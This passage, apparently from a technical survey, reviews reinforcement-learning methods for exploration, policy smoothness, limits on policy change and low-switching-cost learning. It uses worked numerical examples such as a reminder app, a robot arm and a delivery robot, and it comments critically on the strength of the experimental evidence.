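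*Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) makes a small change to ε-greedy. When the agent explores, it picks a random action and a random duration, then repeats the action for that long. The probability that the duration is n steps is proportional to 1/n², so about 61% of durations are a single step and about 6% are ten steps or more. Very long durations are rare, but common enough that the distribution has no finite average.

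In 2020 tests on 57 Atari games, adding the method to R2D2 raised the median score (relative to human players) from 16.44 to 17.77. It also reduced the average shortfall in games where the agent was still worse than humans from 0.102 to 0.077. A more elaborate method, which rewards the agent for reaching novel states, lowered the median to 11.14. The gain from repetition was modest and came mainly in games that are hard to explore, but scores elsewhere fell little.

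Repetition works when an action has much the same effect everywhere, as "move left" does in an open room. Dabney and colleagues expect repeating actions to do worse than ordinary epsilon-greedy in a room full of mines. They also note that an agent could run into a wall for thousands of steps.

### Gathering exploration into periods

Mode-switching exploration separates exploring from ordinary behaviour. In *When Should Agents Explore?*, Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021) gave an agent two modes. In exploit mode it takes the actions it rates highest, and in explore mode it acts at random or seeks novelty. An explore period can last 1, 10 or 100 steps, or the agent can learn which length earns the most reward.

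The agent also needs a rule for when to start exploring. A blind trigger starts a period of exploration after a set number of steps or with a fixed probability. An informed trigger reacts to errors in the agent's reward predictions. Suppose the agent expected 10 more points, and five steps later it has collected 2 and expects another 4. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, 4 of the expected points are missing. If that discrepancy exceeds a threshold, the agent switches to explore mode. The threshold adjusts automatically to keep the average rate of switching near a target.

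In 2021 tests on seven Atari games, exploring in periods within an episode gave better overall scores than exploring one step at a time or for whole episodes. One comparison involved an agent with a blind trigger and an agent with an informed trigger, each of which spent 10% of its steps exploring, in ten-step periods. The blind trigger spaced these periods evenly, while the informed trigger concentrated them in some parts of the game, with long gaps between them. The agent with the informed trigger learned faster. The tests included only three runs per game.

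### What an observer sees

Suppose the reminder app's policy is to send a reminder every morning, but on 20 out of 200 mornings the app explores by choosing at random whether to send one.

| How the app explores | Separate periods of exploration | Reminders missed, on average | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| On scattered mornings | About 18 | 10 | Single missed reminders, seldom two in a row |
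| In ten-morning periods, choosing anew each morning | 2 | 10 | Two stretches in which reminders come and go |
| In ten-morning periods, repeating one choice | 2 | 10 | In each period, either ten missed reminders in a row or nothing unusual |

The user misses the same number of reminders in every case, but grouping them makes the interruptions fewer and longer. If the durations followed Dabney and colleagues' distribution, about one trial in eleven would last a week or more, and one in fifty would last a month or more. A user might barely notice a single missed reminder but conclude after ten in a row that the app had broken. However, developers can announce a grouped trial in advance or avoid a week when the user is ill, which they can't easily do with scattered trials.

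Longer runs of exploratory actions also have larger effects, since several random moves in a row can end a game when a single one would not. ICLR Blogposts' *Behavioral Differences in Mode-Switching Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* compared scattered and grouped exploration on ten Atari games, both with 10% of steps exploratory. With scattered exploration, about 10% of the steps just before an episode ended were exploratory, as expected if exploration had little to do with the ending. With grouped exploration, the share was higher, and the difference grew as the agents improved.

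A user or bystander can also see unusual behaviour after the agent has stopped exploring and gone back to its preferred actions. The agent's first action after an explore period was less predictable under the grouped method, probably because the agent had wandered into states it knew little about.

Episodes also differed more from one another when exploration was grouped. Of a thousand such episodes, the hundred with the least exploration all had less than any episode with scattered exploration, while others had far more than usual. Watching a single episode could therefore give a poor idea of how the agent normally behaves.

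### Penalties for changing the action

The methods so far smooth the exploration but not the policy itself. Even without exploration, a policy can be jerky if it reacts sharply to small changes in the robot's sensor readings. Many robotics teams therefore penalize abrupt actions during training.

One way is to write smoothness into the reward. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) gives a robot with legs and an arm a bonus for each joint that is proportional to

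exp(−|a_t − a_{t−1}| / σ)

where σ now sets how sensitive the bonus is. The bonus is largest when the command doesn't change and shrinks towards zero as the change grows. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) notes two drawbacks of such rewards. The agent has to discover smooth behaviour by random exploration, and engineers have to balance smoothness against the task by hand. Filtering the commands avoids both problems but makes the robot slower to respond when something pushes it.

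Alternatively, developers can put the penalty in the training objective. CATS, the method in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, penalises the squared difference between the policy's preferred actions in consecutive states:

usual loss + (k/K) · λ · average of ‖μ(s) − μ(s′)‖²

Here s′ is the state that follows s, λ is the final strength of the penalty, k is the number of steps so far and K is the planned total. The penalty starts at zero and grows steadily, so the agent can learn what earns reward before it has to move smoothly.

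On five simulated tasks, each with two learning algorithms, CATS lowered the measure of rapid changes in action by 63.2% on average without lowering returns. The researchers also tested policies on a real robot arm, which had to hold its hand within 10 cm of a target for one second. The policy trained with CATS succeeded on 26 of 36 targets, compared with 3 for the policy trained without a penalty, which kept the arm oscillating. An older method, which also penalises differences between the actions in neighbouring states, succeeded on 18. On a second task, placing a cube, CATS succeeded in 5 of ten attempts, the policy without a penalty in 4 and the older method in 6, but ten attempts each are too few to show which is better.

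The gradual schedule assumes a planned end to training, which is a problem for an agent that never stops learning. Its designers say they want a smooth final policy, not smooth behaviour throughout training. Once the penalty reaches full strength, a continual learner would have to learn everything new under it. When the researchers applied the full penalty from the start, SAC's return on the simulated four-legged Ant was 2,572, compared with 4,251 under the gradual schedule and 3,656 with no penalty. An agent that already has a good policy might lose less, but the experiment gives some reason to expect slower adaptation.

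In *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026) describe a trade-off between smoothness and expressiveness, because a policy that must give similar actions in similar states can't make every sharp distinction a task may need. Their redesigned penalty still helped a four-legged robot cope with sudden changes in its target walking speed.

A penalty on the preferred action also leaves the exploration noise unchanged. For this reason, Raffin and colleagues said the older method in the robot-arm test was limited to training in simulation. López and Cruz point out that engineers can combine the two approaches, using a penalty to smooth the policy and red noise to smooth the exploration.

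### Rewarding an agent for keeping to one strategy

Kashirskiy and Makarov (2026), in *SuS*, propose rewarding the agent for keeping its strategy consistent. A separate network summarises the agent's apparent strategy before and after each action as a list of numbers, and the agent earns a bonus when the two lists are similar. A second bonus rewards surprising changes of strategy, so that the agent doesn't repeat itself.

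The evidence for this is thin. In an experiment with a small language model trained on grade-school mathematics, accuracy on 200 test problems rose from 12.1% to 14.2%, or by about four problems. The stability bonus alone gave 12.5%. The text defines the stability bonus as the similarity between the two summaries, but the algorithm uses one minus the similarity, which would reward change, so it's unclear what the model was rewarded for. The listed settings also give the surprise bonus a weight of zero, which would make the full method identical to the stability-only version, yet their scores differ. The full method also roughly doubled the variety of the model's strategies, which is hard to count as steadier behaviour.

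### Smooth episodes under a changing policy

Continuity cost and jerk compare actions a step or two apart in the same episode. Raffin and colleagues updated the policy only after an episode had ended, partly to separate the effects of the noise from those of the updates. López and Cruz also updated between episodes, making one update for each step in the episode, up to 100 at a time. Neither study measured how much the policy changed between episodes.

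A policy could change a lot between episodes, since 100 updates were enough to change R2D2's preferred action in a large share of states in most of the Atari games. A robot arm might reach smoothly for a cup from the left in one episode and, after a batch of updates, from the right in the next. Both movements would have low jerk, but someone who had learned to stand on the right would now be in the way.

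## Can each change of policy be kept small?

Developers can prevent sudden changes, such as the robot arm's switch from left to right, by limiting how much each update can change the policy. They usually do this with a mixture update or a KL limit.

A mixture update keeps most of the old policy. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this rule, which they called conservative policy iteration:

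new policy = (1 − α) × old policy + α × candidate policy

The candidate is the policy that is best according to the latest estimates, and α is its weight in the new policy, between 0 and 1. Suppose the reminder app sends a reminder with probability 0.5, and always sending one is best according to its new estimates. With α = 0.1, the probability rises to 0.55 after one update and 0.595 after the next. The total variation distance between the old and new policies can't exceed α in any state, including states outside the training data and states where policy churn has reversed the candidate's choice.

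With a KL limit, the agent picks the policy its data favour most among those within a set KL divergence of the current one. This is the limit that Schulman and colleagues used in their trust region method. For a policy that draws its action from a Gaussian distribution with a fixed standard deviation σ, the divergence has a simple form:

KL = (shift in the mean)² / (2σ²)

If σ is 0.5 and the limit is 0.02, the mean may shift by up to √(2 × 0.25 × 0.02) = 0.1 per update. The total variation distance between the old and new policies is then about 0.08, so their random draws can be arranged to give the same action about 92% of the time.

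A mixture limits how often the agent acts differently, but not how different the action is. If the arm draws from the mixture at every step, a tenth of its commands come from the policy that reaches from the right, and it jerks between the left and right approaches. If it draws once per reach, one reach in ten comes from the right. With a Gaussian policy under a KL limit, the arm instead shifts its path slightly at each update. This change is smoother, but a path halfway between the two approaches may run into the cup.

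### Data about the wrong states

Small steps became popular mainly because of a problem with the data, rather than for users' comfort. An agent estimates the value of actions from experience that its old policy gathered. Its estimates may be poor in states the old policy seldom visited, and a new policy may visit those states often. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the ideal training data would come from the states the new policy visits, which are unknown until after the update. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains that small steps help because similar policies visit similar states, so the values estimated for one are a good guide to the other.

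Kakade and Langford worked out how much harm a large policy change can do. Their bound depends on the discount factor γ, a number just below 1 that sets how much less a reward counts with each step of delay. If the value estimates are wrong by at most ε in any state, switching completely to the policy that looks best under those estimates can lower the true value by up to 2γε/(1 − γ). They scale values to lie between 0 and the largest possible reward, R. With γ = 0.99, an error of 1% of R allows a loss of 198% of R, which is more than the whole range of values, so the bound guarantees nothing.

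For a mixture update they proved that

gain ≥ α/(1 − γ) × [A − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α))]

Here A is the candidate's average advantage, which is how much better its actions are than the old policy's, averaged over the states the old policy visits. ε is now the largest size of that difference in any single state. For small α, the first part of the gain grows in proportion to α, while the possible loss from reaching unfamiliar states grows in proportion to α². If A is positive, a small enough α therefore guarantees an improvement, even if the candidate is worse than the old policy in some states.

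The α this requires is tiny. Kakade and Langford recommend α = (1 − γ)A/(4R), which guarantees a gain of A²/(8R). With γ = 0.99 and an advantage A of 0.1R, α is 0.00025 and the guaranteed gain is about 0.1% of R. Even the largest possible advantage gives only α = 0.0025, which *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* also quotes for this discount factor. With α = 0.0025, the agent needs about 920 updates to give a single candidate 90% of the weight.

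Their algorithm also assumes that the agent can restart from states the designers choose, so that it learns about states its policy rarely reaches. Kakade and Langford acknowledge that this is a much stronger assumption than having a single course of experience with no resets. A deployed health app can't reset, because it can't return a user to an earlier state.

Practical algorithms change the policy more in each update and give up the guarantee of improvement. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* cites earlier measurements in which Schulman and colleagues' trust region method and its successor PPO kept the average KL near 0.05 per update, at least 20 times too large to guarantee improvement. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL of 0.05 still means the average total variation is below 0.16. The 2021 algorithm Muesli was designed to favour total variations of up to 0.46, which would let nearly half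 of the agent's decisions change in one update.

In *Deep Conservative Policy Iteration*, Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist (2019) reported that researchers had rarely implemented mixture updates, and never with neural networks. They introduced a neural-network version for discrete actions, with mixture rates that adapt during learning, and tested it thoroughly on Cartpole, a simple pole-balancing task. An exact mixture requires keeping every earlier network, while a single network trained to imitate the mixture may exceed the cap on policy change in some states. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that conservative policy iteration still had no version that guaranteed improvement at each step when the value function was approximated, for example by a neural network.

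### Small steps add up

A cap on each update doesn't limit how far the policy moves over many updates. In the Gaussian example, if the data favour a larger action at every update, the mean can rise by 0.1 each time.

| Updates | Total shift in the mean | KL from the starting policy | Total variation from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.68 |
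| 20 | 2.0 | 8 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 50 | Over 0.999 |

After fifty updates, the policy has almost nothing in common with the one it started from, although every update stayed within the limit. The KL values of the fifty updates add up to 1, but the KL between the first and last policies is 50, because KL grows with the square of the number of steps when the policy drifts steadily. If each update had moved the mean up or down at random, the KL between the first and last policies would have averaged 1. A developer who logs only the size of each step can't tell steady drift from random movement.

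Mixtures drift too. With α = 0.1, the original policy's share falls below half after seven updates and below a tenth after 22.

Developers can bound the drift by limiting the policy's distance from a fixed reference, such as the policy they tested before release. This also limits what the agent can learn. If the KL from the reference may never exceed 0.02, the mean in the example can never move more than 0.1 from where it began. An agent whose best action lies 1.0 away could cover only a tenth of the distance, however much data it collected. Reaching the best action would take a limit of 2, but developers usually don't know in advance how far away the best policy is.

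The two limits can be combined. With 0.02 per update and 2 in total, the agent could take ten full steps in one direction and would then have to wait until someone approved a new reference. Each approval permits a further stretch of drift, so the total is bounded only if somebody also compares the new reference with the original. (Whether closeness to a trusted policy makes an agent safe is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

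### What slow adoption costs

Suppose a candidate policy earns g more per day than the old one, and the agent makes one mixture update a day with α = 0.1. On the first day the agent uses the candidate for a tenth of its decisions and forgoes 0.9g. On the second day it forgoes 0.81g, then 0.729g, and so on. The total is

0.9g + 0.81g + 0.729g + … = 9g

or (1 − α)/α × g for any other weight. Slow adoption thus costs nine days' worth of the improvement. With the α of 0.0025 from the theory, it costs 399 days' worth.

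This calculation assumes that reward rises in proportion to the candidate's share, which is reasonable for one-off decisions such as a reminder but too optimistic when the benefit depends on several new actions in a row. Suppose a delivery robot has found a better route that requires ten new turns, and it draws from the mixture separately at each turn. When the candidate's share reaches a half, the robot completes the new route about once in a thousand attempts. If a partly completed route earns no more than the old one, the total reward lost during the change is about 27g instead of 9g. Drawing once per trip reduces the loss to 9g again.

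Slow adoption can reduce the loss if the candidate turns out to be worse. If the candidate loses g a day and the developers find out after five days, an outright switch loses 5g and the mixture only about 1.3g. But this benefit depends on why the discovery took five days. If the results arrive late, for instance because annoyed users take several days to delete the app, the mixture limits the damage in the meantime. If the agent instead needs five days' worth of decisions under the new policy to detect the problem, the mixture takes about eleven days to collect them and also loses about 5g, though more gradually.

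### Exploring within a set distance

When policy updates are small, the agent has probably already explored the actions on the side the policy moved from. A Gaussian policy still tries both sides equally often. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) describes this as one of two ways in which SAC and TD3 waste exploration. The other arises because both algorithms train two value networks, called critics, and use the lower of their estimates to avoid overrating actions. If the lower estimate has a false peak, the policy concentrates there and seldom tries the actions that would expose the mistake.

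Optimistic Actor-Critic, or OAC, learns its main policy from the cautious estimate but explores with a second policy. This second policy favours actions that might be good, within a KL limit of the main one. The agent computes it afresh at every step, as follows:

1. It averages the two critics' estimates and takes half the gap between them as a measure of uncertainty. It then adds the uncertainty, multiplied by a factor β, to the average. The result is an optimistic estimate. With β = 1, it equals the higher of the two.
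2. It finds the slope g of the optimistic estimate at the main policy's mean action, μ. Near μ, it treats the estimate as a straight line (or a flat plane, if the action has several components).
3. It looks for the Gaussian policy with the highest expected optimistic value whose KL from the main policy is at most δ.

The third step has an exact solution. On a flat plane, the expected value depends only on the mean of the exploration policy. Changing its spread would use up part of the KL allowance and gain nothing, so the exploration policy keeps the main policy's covariance matrix, Σ, which describes the size and correlation of the noise in each component. The task is then to choose the mean m that maximises gᵀm subject to

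½ (m − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (m − μ) ≤ δ

At the best point, the slope of the objective must be a multiple λ of the slope of the constraint, which means that g = λΣ⁻¹(m − μ), or m − μ = Σg/λ. Substituting this into the constraint, with the whole allowance used, gives λ = √(gᵀΣg / 2δ). The exploration mean is therefore

m = μ + √(2δ) × Σg / √(gᵀΣg)

With a single action component, this is a shift of σ√(2δ) in the direction that increases the optimistic estimate. With σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.02, the shift is 0.1, the same as the largest permitted update in the earlier example.

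Suppose that for an action x above the current mean, one critic predicts a value of 10 + 2x and the other predicts 9 − x. The lower estimate falls as x increases, so the main policy moves down. With β = 1, the optimistic estimate is 10 + 2x, so the exploration policy moves up by 0.1 and tests whether the higher estimate is right. The exploration policy always shifts by the full amount allowed, however steep the slope is and even where the critics nearly agree. The shift shrinks only when the policy's own noise does.

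In 2019 tests on five simulated robots, OAC did somewhat better than SAC on Ant, matched it on Walker, and had the best final score of any method on Hopper. HalfCheetah's results varied too much to rank the methods. The clearest gain was on Humanoid, the hardest of the five tasks and one that the researchers hadn't used for tuning. With four training updates per step, OAC's final score there was 5,033 ± 147 and SAC's was 4,586 ± 117, though OAC also used a slightly different setting for its target networks. When Ciosek and colleagues shifted the exploration policy towards the cautious estimate instead, performance dropped on Humanoid but changed little or not at all on the other tasks, so the optimism seems to matter mainly on hard tasks.

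These results are weak evidence that an agent can explore well while staying close to its current policy, because the tuned limits were very loose. The shift √(2δ) was 6.86 standard deviations in the main experiments (a KL limit of about 23.5) and 3.69 in those with four updates per step (a limit of about 6.8). The total variation between the two policies exceeds 0.99 at the larger shift and is about 0.93 at the smaller one, so the exploring robot almost never took an action that its main policy was likely to take. Ciosek and colleagues found that a broad range of shifts worked well on Ant, so a tighter limit may reduce performance only slightly there, but they had no reason to look for the smallest shift that still helps. They judged stability by comparing scores across individual runs, where OAC and SAC looked alike.

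The limit also applies only to the difference between the exploration policy and the current main policy. It doesn't restrict how far the main policy moves from one update to the next, so an agent meant to behave steadily would need a separate limit on that change.

### One policy to explore, another to perform

Researchers have separated the two roles further by giving each policy its own goal. Many exploration methods add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, such as 1/√N for a state visited N times. An agent with a single policy then learns to maximise the task reward plus the bonus, and this combined goal changes as the bonuses shrink. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022) trained an exploration policy on the task reward plus the bonus and used it to collect all the data. They then trained an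 exploitation policy on those data, using the task reward alone.

Tests of the method used DeepSea, a grid with a goal in the far corner, and Hallway, a corridor where the agent must find a goal and stay there. In some of the harder tasks, the exploitation policy needed up to 40% fewer episodes to reach high scores than the best single-policy agent. It was also less sensitive to the size of the bonus. However, the version based on DQN did badly in Hallway, and scores in many tasks varied widely from run to run.

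Schäfer and colleagues attribute much of this variation to the exploration and exploitation policies diverging. To learn from the exploration policy's data, the actor-critic versions weight each action by the exploitation policy's probability of taking it, divided by the exploration policy's probability. If these are 0.9 and 0.01, the sample gets a weight of 90, and a few such samples can dominate an update. Some of the drops in score coincided with unstable weights.

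They therefore added a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the policies. In trials on one task from each environment, the penalty kept the policies close and made scores less variable, even when the exploration policy optimised only the bonus. Without the penalty, such an exploration policy moved further away, and the exploitation policy seemed to perform worse in Hallway, although it still solved DeepSea.

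The penalty can pull either policy towards the other, and the choice matters for a deployed agent because the exploration policy chooses the actions users see. Pulling the exploration policy towards the exploitation policy makes those actions more ordinary. Pulling the exploitation policy towards the exploration policy may steady learning just as well, but it makes the better policy behave more oddly.

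Whitney (2021), in *Techniques for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, combined the task and exploration policies in another way. His method, DEEP, multiplies the probabilities that the two policies give each action, then rescales the products to add up to one. If the task policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the exploration policy gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the products are 0.18 and 0.08, so the agent takes the actions with probabilities of about 0.69 and 0.31. An action that the task policy makes very unlikely therefore stays rare unless the exploration policy overwhelmingly favours it.

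In a grid world where the agents began with 20 episodes from a skilled policy, DEEP explored far more than an agent with a single policy and a bonus, yet its task policy performed as well as an agent that didn't explore at all. The comparison measured performance with exploration switched off. A deployed agent that is still learning would have to keep exploring, so its users would get the combined policy.

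### Changing the data instead of the step

If the trouble with large updates is that the data come from the wrong states, the agent could collect better data and keep the large updates. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, published in 2026, takes this approach. Its central result is a lower limit on the gain from any update:

gain ≥ (A′ − error) / (1 − γ)

Here A′ is the estimated advantage of the new policy and "error" is the average error in the value estimates, both measured over the states that the new policy visits. The size of the update doesn't appear, so an agent with accurate estimates in those states can safely make a large change.

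The method that puts this into practice uses two policies. The agent holds a target policy fixed while improving its estimates of that policy's value. A separate behaviour policy collects the data, and after every round the agent shifts it towards actions with higher estimated value. The behaviour policy thus gradually reaches the states that the next target policy will visit. It becomes the new target once the value estimates have nearly stopped changing, or after a maximum number of rounds. A simpler variant switches after a set number of rounds.

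The researchers added both variants to PPO and compared them with ordinary PPO on 16 Atari games and 12 simulated control tasks. The last two columns show the average KL divergence when the target changed, as a multiple of PPO's.

| Tasks and switching rule | Median score, relative to PPO | Change in the target policy | Change in the acting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, set interval | 104% | 6.1 | 0.9 |
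| Atari, when estimates settle | 105% | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Control, set interval | 97% | 14.9 | 1.4 |
| Control, when estimates settle | 100% | 1.1 | 1.05 |

On Atari, the variant that waits for the estimates to settle scored higher than PPO in 11 games. The difference was significant in six of them by a lenient statistical standard, and neither variant was significantly worse than PPO in any game. The variant with a set interval made only a ninth as many updates to its target policy as PPO made to its policy. It did less well on the control tasks, scoring 73% of PPO's result on a two-legged walker and 78% on a pushing task. The researchers suspect that the control policies had too little randomness, which makes the weights used to learn from another policy's data unreliable.

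The guarantee also has conditions that nobody can check during training. The method takes stable estimates as a sign of accuracy, but a neural network's estimates can settle on wrong values. The theory assumes that the errors stay below some limit, which neural networks don't ensure.

Users do not see the large jumps in this method, because the target policy never acts. When the target policy changes, it takes on a policy that is one ordinary PPO update away from the one already acting. The acting policy still changes in steps limited by PPO's usual cap, which the researchers say their method needs. Their results therefore undermine the case for small steps in the policy an agent is evaluating, but not in the policy that users see. A developer who let only the target policy act would expose users to the full jump and lose the data that made the jump reasonable.

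## Can an agent learn with only a few changes of policy?

If experts must approve each new policy, an agent that changes its policy slightly every minute needs a new approval every minute, even if each change is small enough to satisfy a limit on step size. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost* (Qiao, Yin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a recommender system, which can gather millions of new data points in minutes, while deploying a new policy often takes weeks. If the environment stays the same, an agent that rarely changes its policy can learn almost as well as one that updates constantly.

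### Waiting until the data have doubled

Under the doubling rule, the agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state, and it recomputes its policy only when one of these counts has doubled since the last update. A state-action pair that the agent visits a million times triggers 20 updates, at visits 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 524,288. Half of these updates come in the first thousand visits, and none in the last 475,000. Qiao and colleagues trace the idea to UCB2, a 2002 algorithm for bandit problems.

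The agent loses little by waiting to update its policy, because the error of an average typically shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Even just before an update, the old policy rests on at least half of the available data, so its estimates are at most about 1.4 times as uncertain as estimates from all the data. The regret bound grows by a similar constant factor, while the number of updates falls from a million to 20.

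Agents that use this rule usually explore through optimism instead of random actions. They add a bonus to the estimated values of actions they have rarely tried, then take the action with the highest total. The policy is deterministic, so between updates the agent always takes the same action in the same state.

Users may still find the resulting behaviour odd. Suppose the reminder app has sent 100 reminders with an average reward of 0.50 and skipped 16 with an average reward of 0.40, and the bonus after n trials is 1/√n. Adding the bonus to each average gives 0.60 for sending and 0.65 for skipping, so the app skips. If it recomputed its policy every morning and the averages stayed the same, it would send a reminder again after about ten mornings. Under the doubling rule, it skips 16 mornings, until the number of skips reaches 32, then sends reminders for 100 mornings, then skips 32 more.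 The policy changes only three times in five months, but the user goes a month without a reminder.

Each state-action pair has its own count, so a larger problem needs more changes of policy. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and T the total number of steps over all episodes. With the doubling rule, an agent can learn with O(HSA log T) changes of policy, where O(·) means "at most a constant times". The bound includes H because the best action can depend on how many steps remain. *Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a logarithmic number of changes with a short burn-in, the initial period before the guarantee on regret takes effect.

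### Many states, few features

Counting visits is no use when almost every state is new. A medical agent may never see the same combination of symptoms and test results twice. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *A Provably Efficient Algorithm for Linear Markov Decision Process*, handle this with a linear model. They describe each state-action pair by a list of d features, φ, and assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of these features. For each step of the episode, the agent keeps a matrix

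Λ = λI + Σ φφᵀ

The sum runs over all the data so far, and the small term λI keeps the matrix invertible. Λ measures how much information the agent has in each direction of the feature space. The agent changes its policy when the information in some direction has doubled since the last change. If every state-action pair has its own feature, Λ contains the visit counts, and this is the original doubling rule.

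A common variant watches the determinant of Λ, which multiplies together the information in all independent directions. Suppose there are two directions, with 100 units of information in one and 4 in the other, so the determinant is 400. Four more observations in the second direction raise it to 100 × 8 = 800 and trigger an update. Four more in the first direction raise it only to 416. The determinant can also double when no single direction has, so this test triggers updates at least as early. (For example, 150 × 6 = 900.)

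With features of length at most 1 and λ = 1, the determinant is at most (1 + K/d)^d after K episodes, so it can double at most d log₂(1 + K/d) times. With ten features and a million episodes, that allows 166 policy changes for each step of an episode, regardless of the number of states. Gao and colleagues proved that their agent changes policy O(dH log K) times, and their regret bound matches that of an earlier algorithm that can change its policy after every episode.

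Zhao, He and Gu (2023), in *A Nearly Optimal and Low-Switching Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to nonlinear models. Here d is the eluder dimension, which roughly measures how many observations an agent needs before they determine its predictions elsewhere. Their agent needs about dH policy changes, ignoring logarithmic factors, while most earlier methods for such models needed about d²H. The proof assumes that the model can represent the exact result of looking one step ahead from any estimate of future value. Developers would find this assumption hard to verify for a neural network.

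### Fixing the schedule in advance

With the doubling rule, somebody has to monitor the data, and nobody knows beforehand when the next change will come. APEVE, the algorithm that Qiao and colleagues proposed, fixes the dates of all changes before learning starts. It begins with every deterministic policy as a candidate and works in stages. Each stage has three parts:

1. For each combination of step, state and action, the agent picks the remaining candidate that is most likely to reach it, and runs that candidate for a set number of episodes. It goes through the combinations twice, first to build a rough model of the environment and then to refine it.
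2. It uses the refined model to estimate the value of every remaining candidate.
3. It discards the candidates that are clearly worse than the best one.

Stage k lasts 2K^(1 − 1/2^k) episodes, except that the last stage ends when the episodes run out. The table gives these lengths for a million episodes, leaving out constants that depend on H, S and A.

| Stage | Episodes | Largest loss per episode | Largest loss in the stage |
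|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 63,246 | 0.032 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 355,656 | 0.0056 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 579,098 | 0.0024 | 1,373 |

After each stage, the surviving candidates are close enough to the best policy that the agent can run a much longer next stage with the same total loss. So four stages are enough for a million episodes, and the number of stages grows with log log T. The agent runs at most 2HSA policies per stage, so it changes policy O(HSA log log T) times. Qiao and colleagues calculate that log T is about 11.5 for 100,000 steps, while log log T is about 2.4. Even for 10⁸² steps, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, log log T is only 5.2.

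The constants reduce the advantage in practice. In a small problem with five states, two actions and five steps per episode, HSA is 50. Over a million episodes, APEVE would run up to 400 policies, while the doubling rule would make up to 850 updates if the agent visited all pairs equally often. With the constants included, APEVE would therefore save about half of the changes instead of four fifths.

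APEVE also must evaluate every remaining candidate policy. This small problem has about 33 million deterministic policies, and one more state would multiply that number by 32. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not computationally efficient. Its regret bound exceeds the theoretical minimum by a factor of H√S, or about 11 in this example.

Developers could approve the 400 policies in groups, which would be less of a burden than approving them one at a time. Within a group, the agent doesn't need the results of one policy before it chooses the next, so different users could receive the policies at the same time. Each stage in the example needs six groups, which makes 24 groups for the whole million episodes.

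### The fewest changes that will do

Qiao and colleagues proved two lower bounds for problems in which S is at most A^(H/2). An agent whose regret grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors, must make at least a constant times HSA log log T policy changes. An agent whose regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average regret per step approaches zero, must make at least a constant times HSA. The proof builds an environment that is as hard as a bandit problem with about HSA options, where the agent has to change policy to try a different option.

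The log log T factor lets the agent achieve lower regret than it would by exploring once. If it explored once, using at most 2HSA policies, and then followed the best policy it found, its regret would be of order T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 for a million steps, compared with 1,000 for √T. Repeating the exploration over a handful of longer stages reduces the regret to order √T, so an agent in a fixed environment loses little by changing its policy rarely. The advantage of exploring only once is that the exploration doesn't depend on the reward, so if the designers later revise the goal, the agent can compute a new policy from the same data.

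*The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) contains a related result for bandits with a fixed penalty for each change of option. As long as the distribution of rewards stays the same, these penalties do not change the paper's lower bound on long-run regret.

### When the rewards keep changing

The doubling rule and APEVE both change policy less and less often, which makes sense only if old data remain valid. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *Near-Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Switching Costs*, studied the opposite extreme, where losses (the negative of rewards) can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. An action that has worked well so far may then turn out badly tomorrow. They proved that an agent that makes N changes of policy can't guarantee a regret below about

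T × √(HSA / N)

where T now counts episodes and the regret leaves out the cost of the changes themselves. The table gives the bound for a million episodes, without HSA and other constants.

| Changes of policy | Lowest regret the agent can guarantee |
|---|---|
| 3 | 577,000 |
| 20 | 224,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

To achieve a regret of order √T, the agent needs a number of policy changes proportional to T, with a new policy in almost every episode. With only log log T changes, or about three when T is a million, its regret grows in proportion to T. If each change also adds a fixed penalty, the best compromise is about T^(2/3) changes and a regret of the same order. Shi and colleagues designed an algorithm that achieves this when the agent knows how its actions affect the next state. It changes policy about once every T^(1/3) episodes, or once every hundred episodes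 when T is a million.

Most real environments are somewhere between these extremes, since workloads and tastes drift, and old conditions often return. Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*, simulated a web service using traffic records from a production cluster. A proxy sends each request to a server and, if the answer takes too long, sends a duplicate to another server. Sending duplicates sooner speeds up more slow requests but puts more load on the servers. Every half second, the agent chose either one of six waiting times before duplication or no duplication, aiming to keep even the slowest responses fast. The best choice depends on how many requests arrive and how large they are.

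In these 2022 tests, an agent that explored only at the beginning did badly when a new workload arrived. So the researchers let the agent explore once for each type of workload and keep a separate policy for each. The agent switched between policies using a detector that tracked the rate and size of requests. On a day of traffic that changed slowly but considerably, this agent did 22% better on average than one that kept updating a single policy. The detector could be wrong 10% of the time without harming performance, but it relied on the researchers' knowledge of the system. A general-purpose method for detecting change performed poorly, and on traffic with quick, abrupt changes it created new policies at random.

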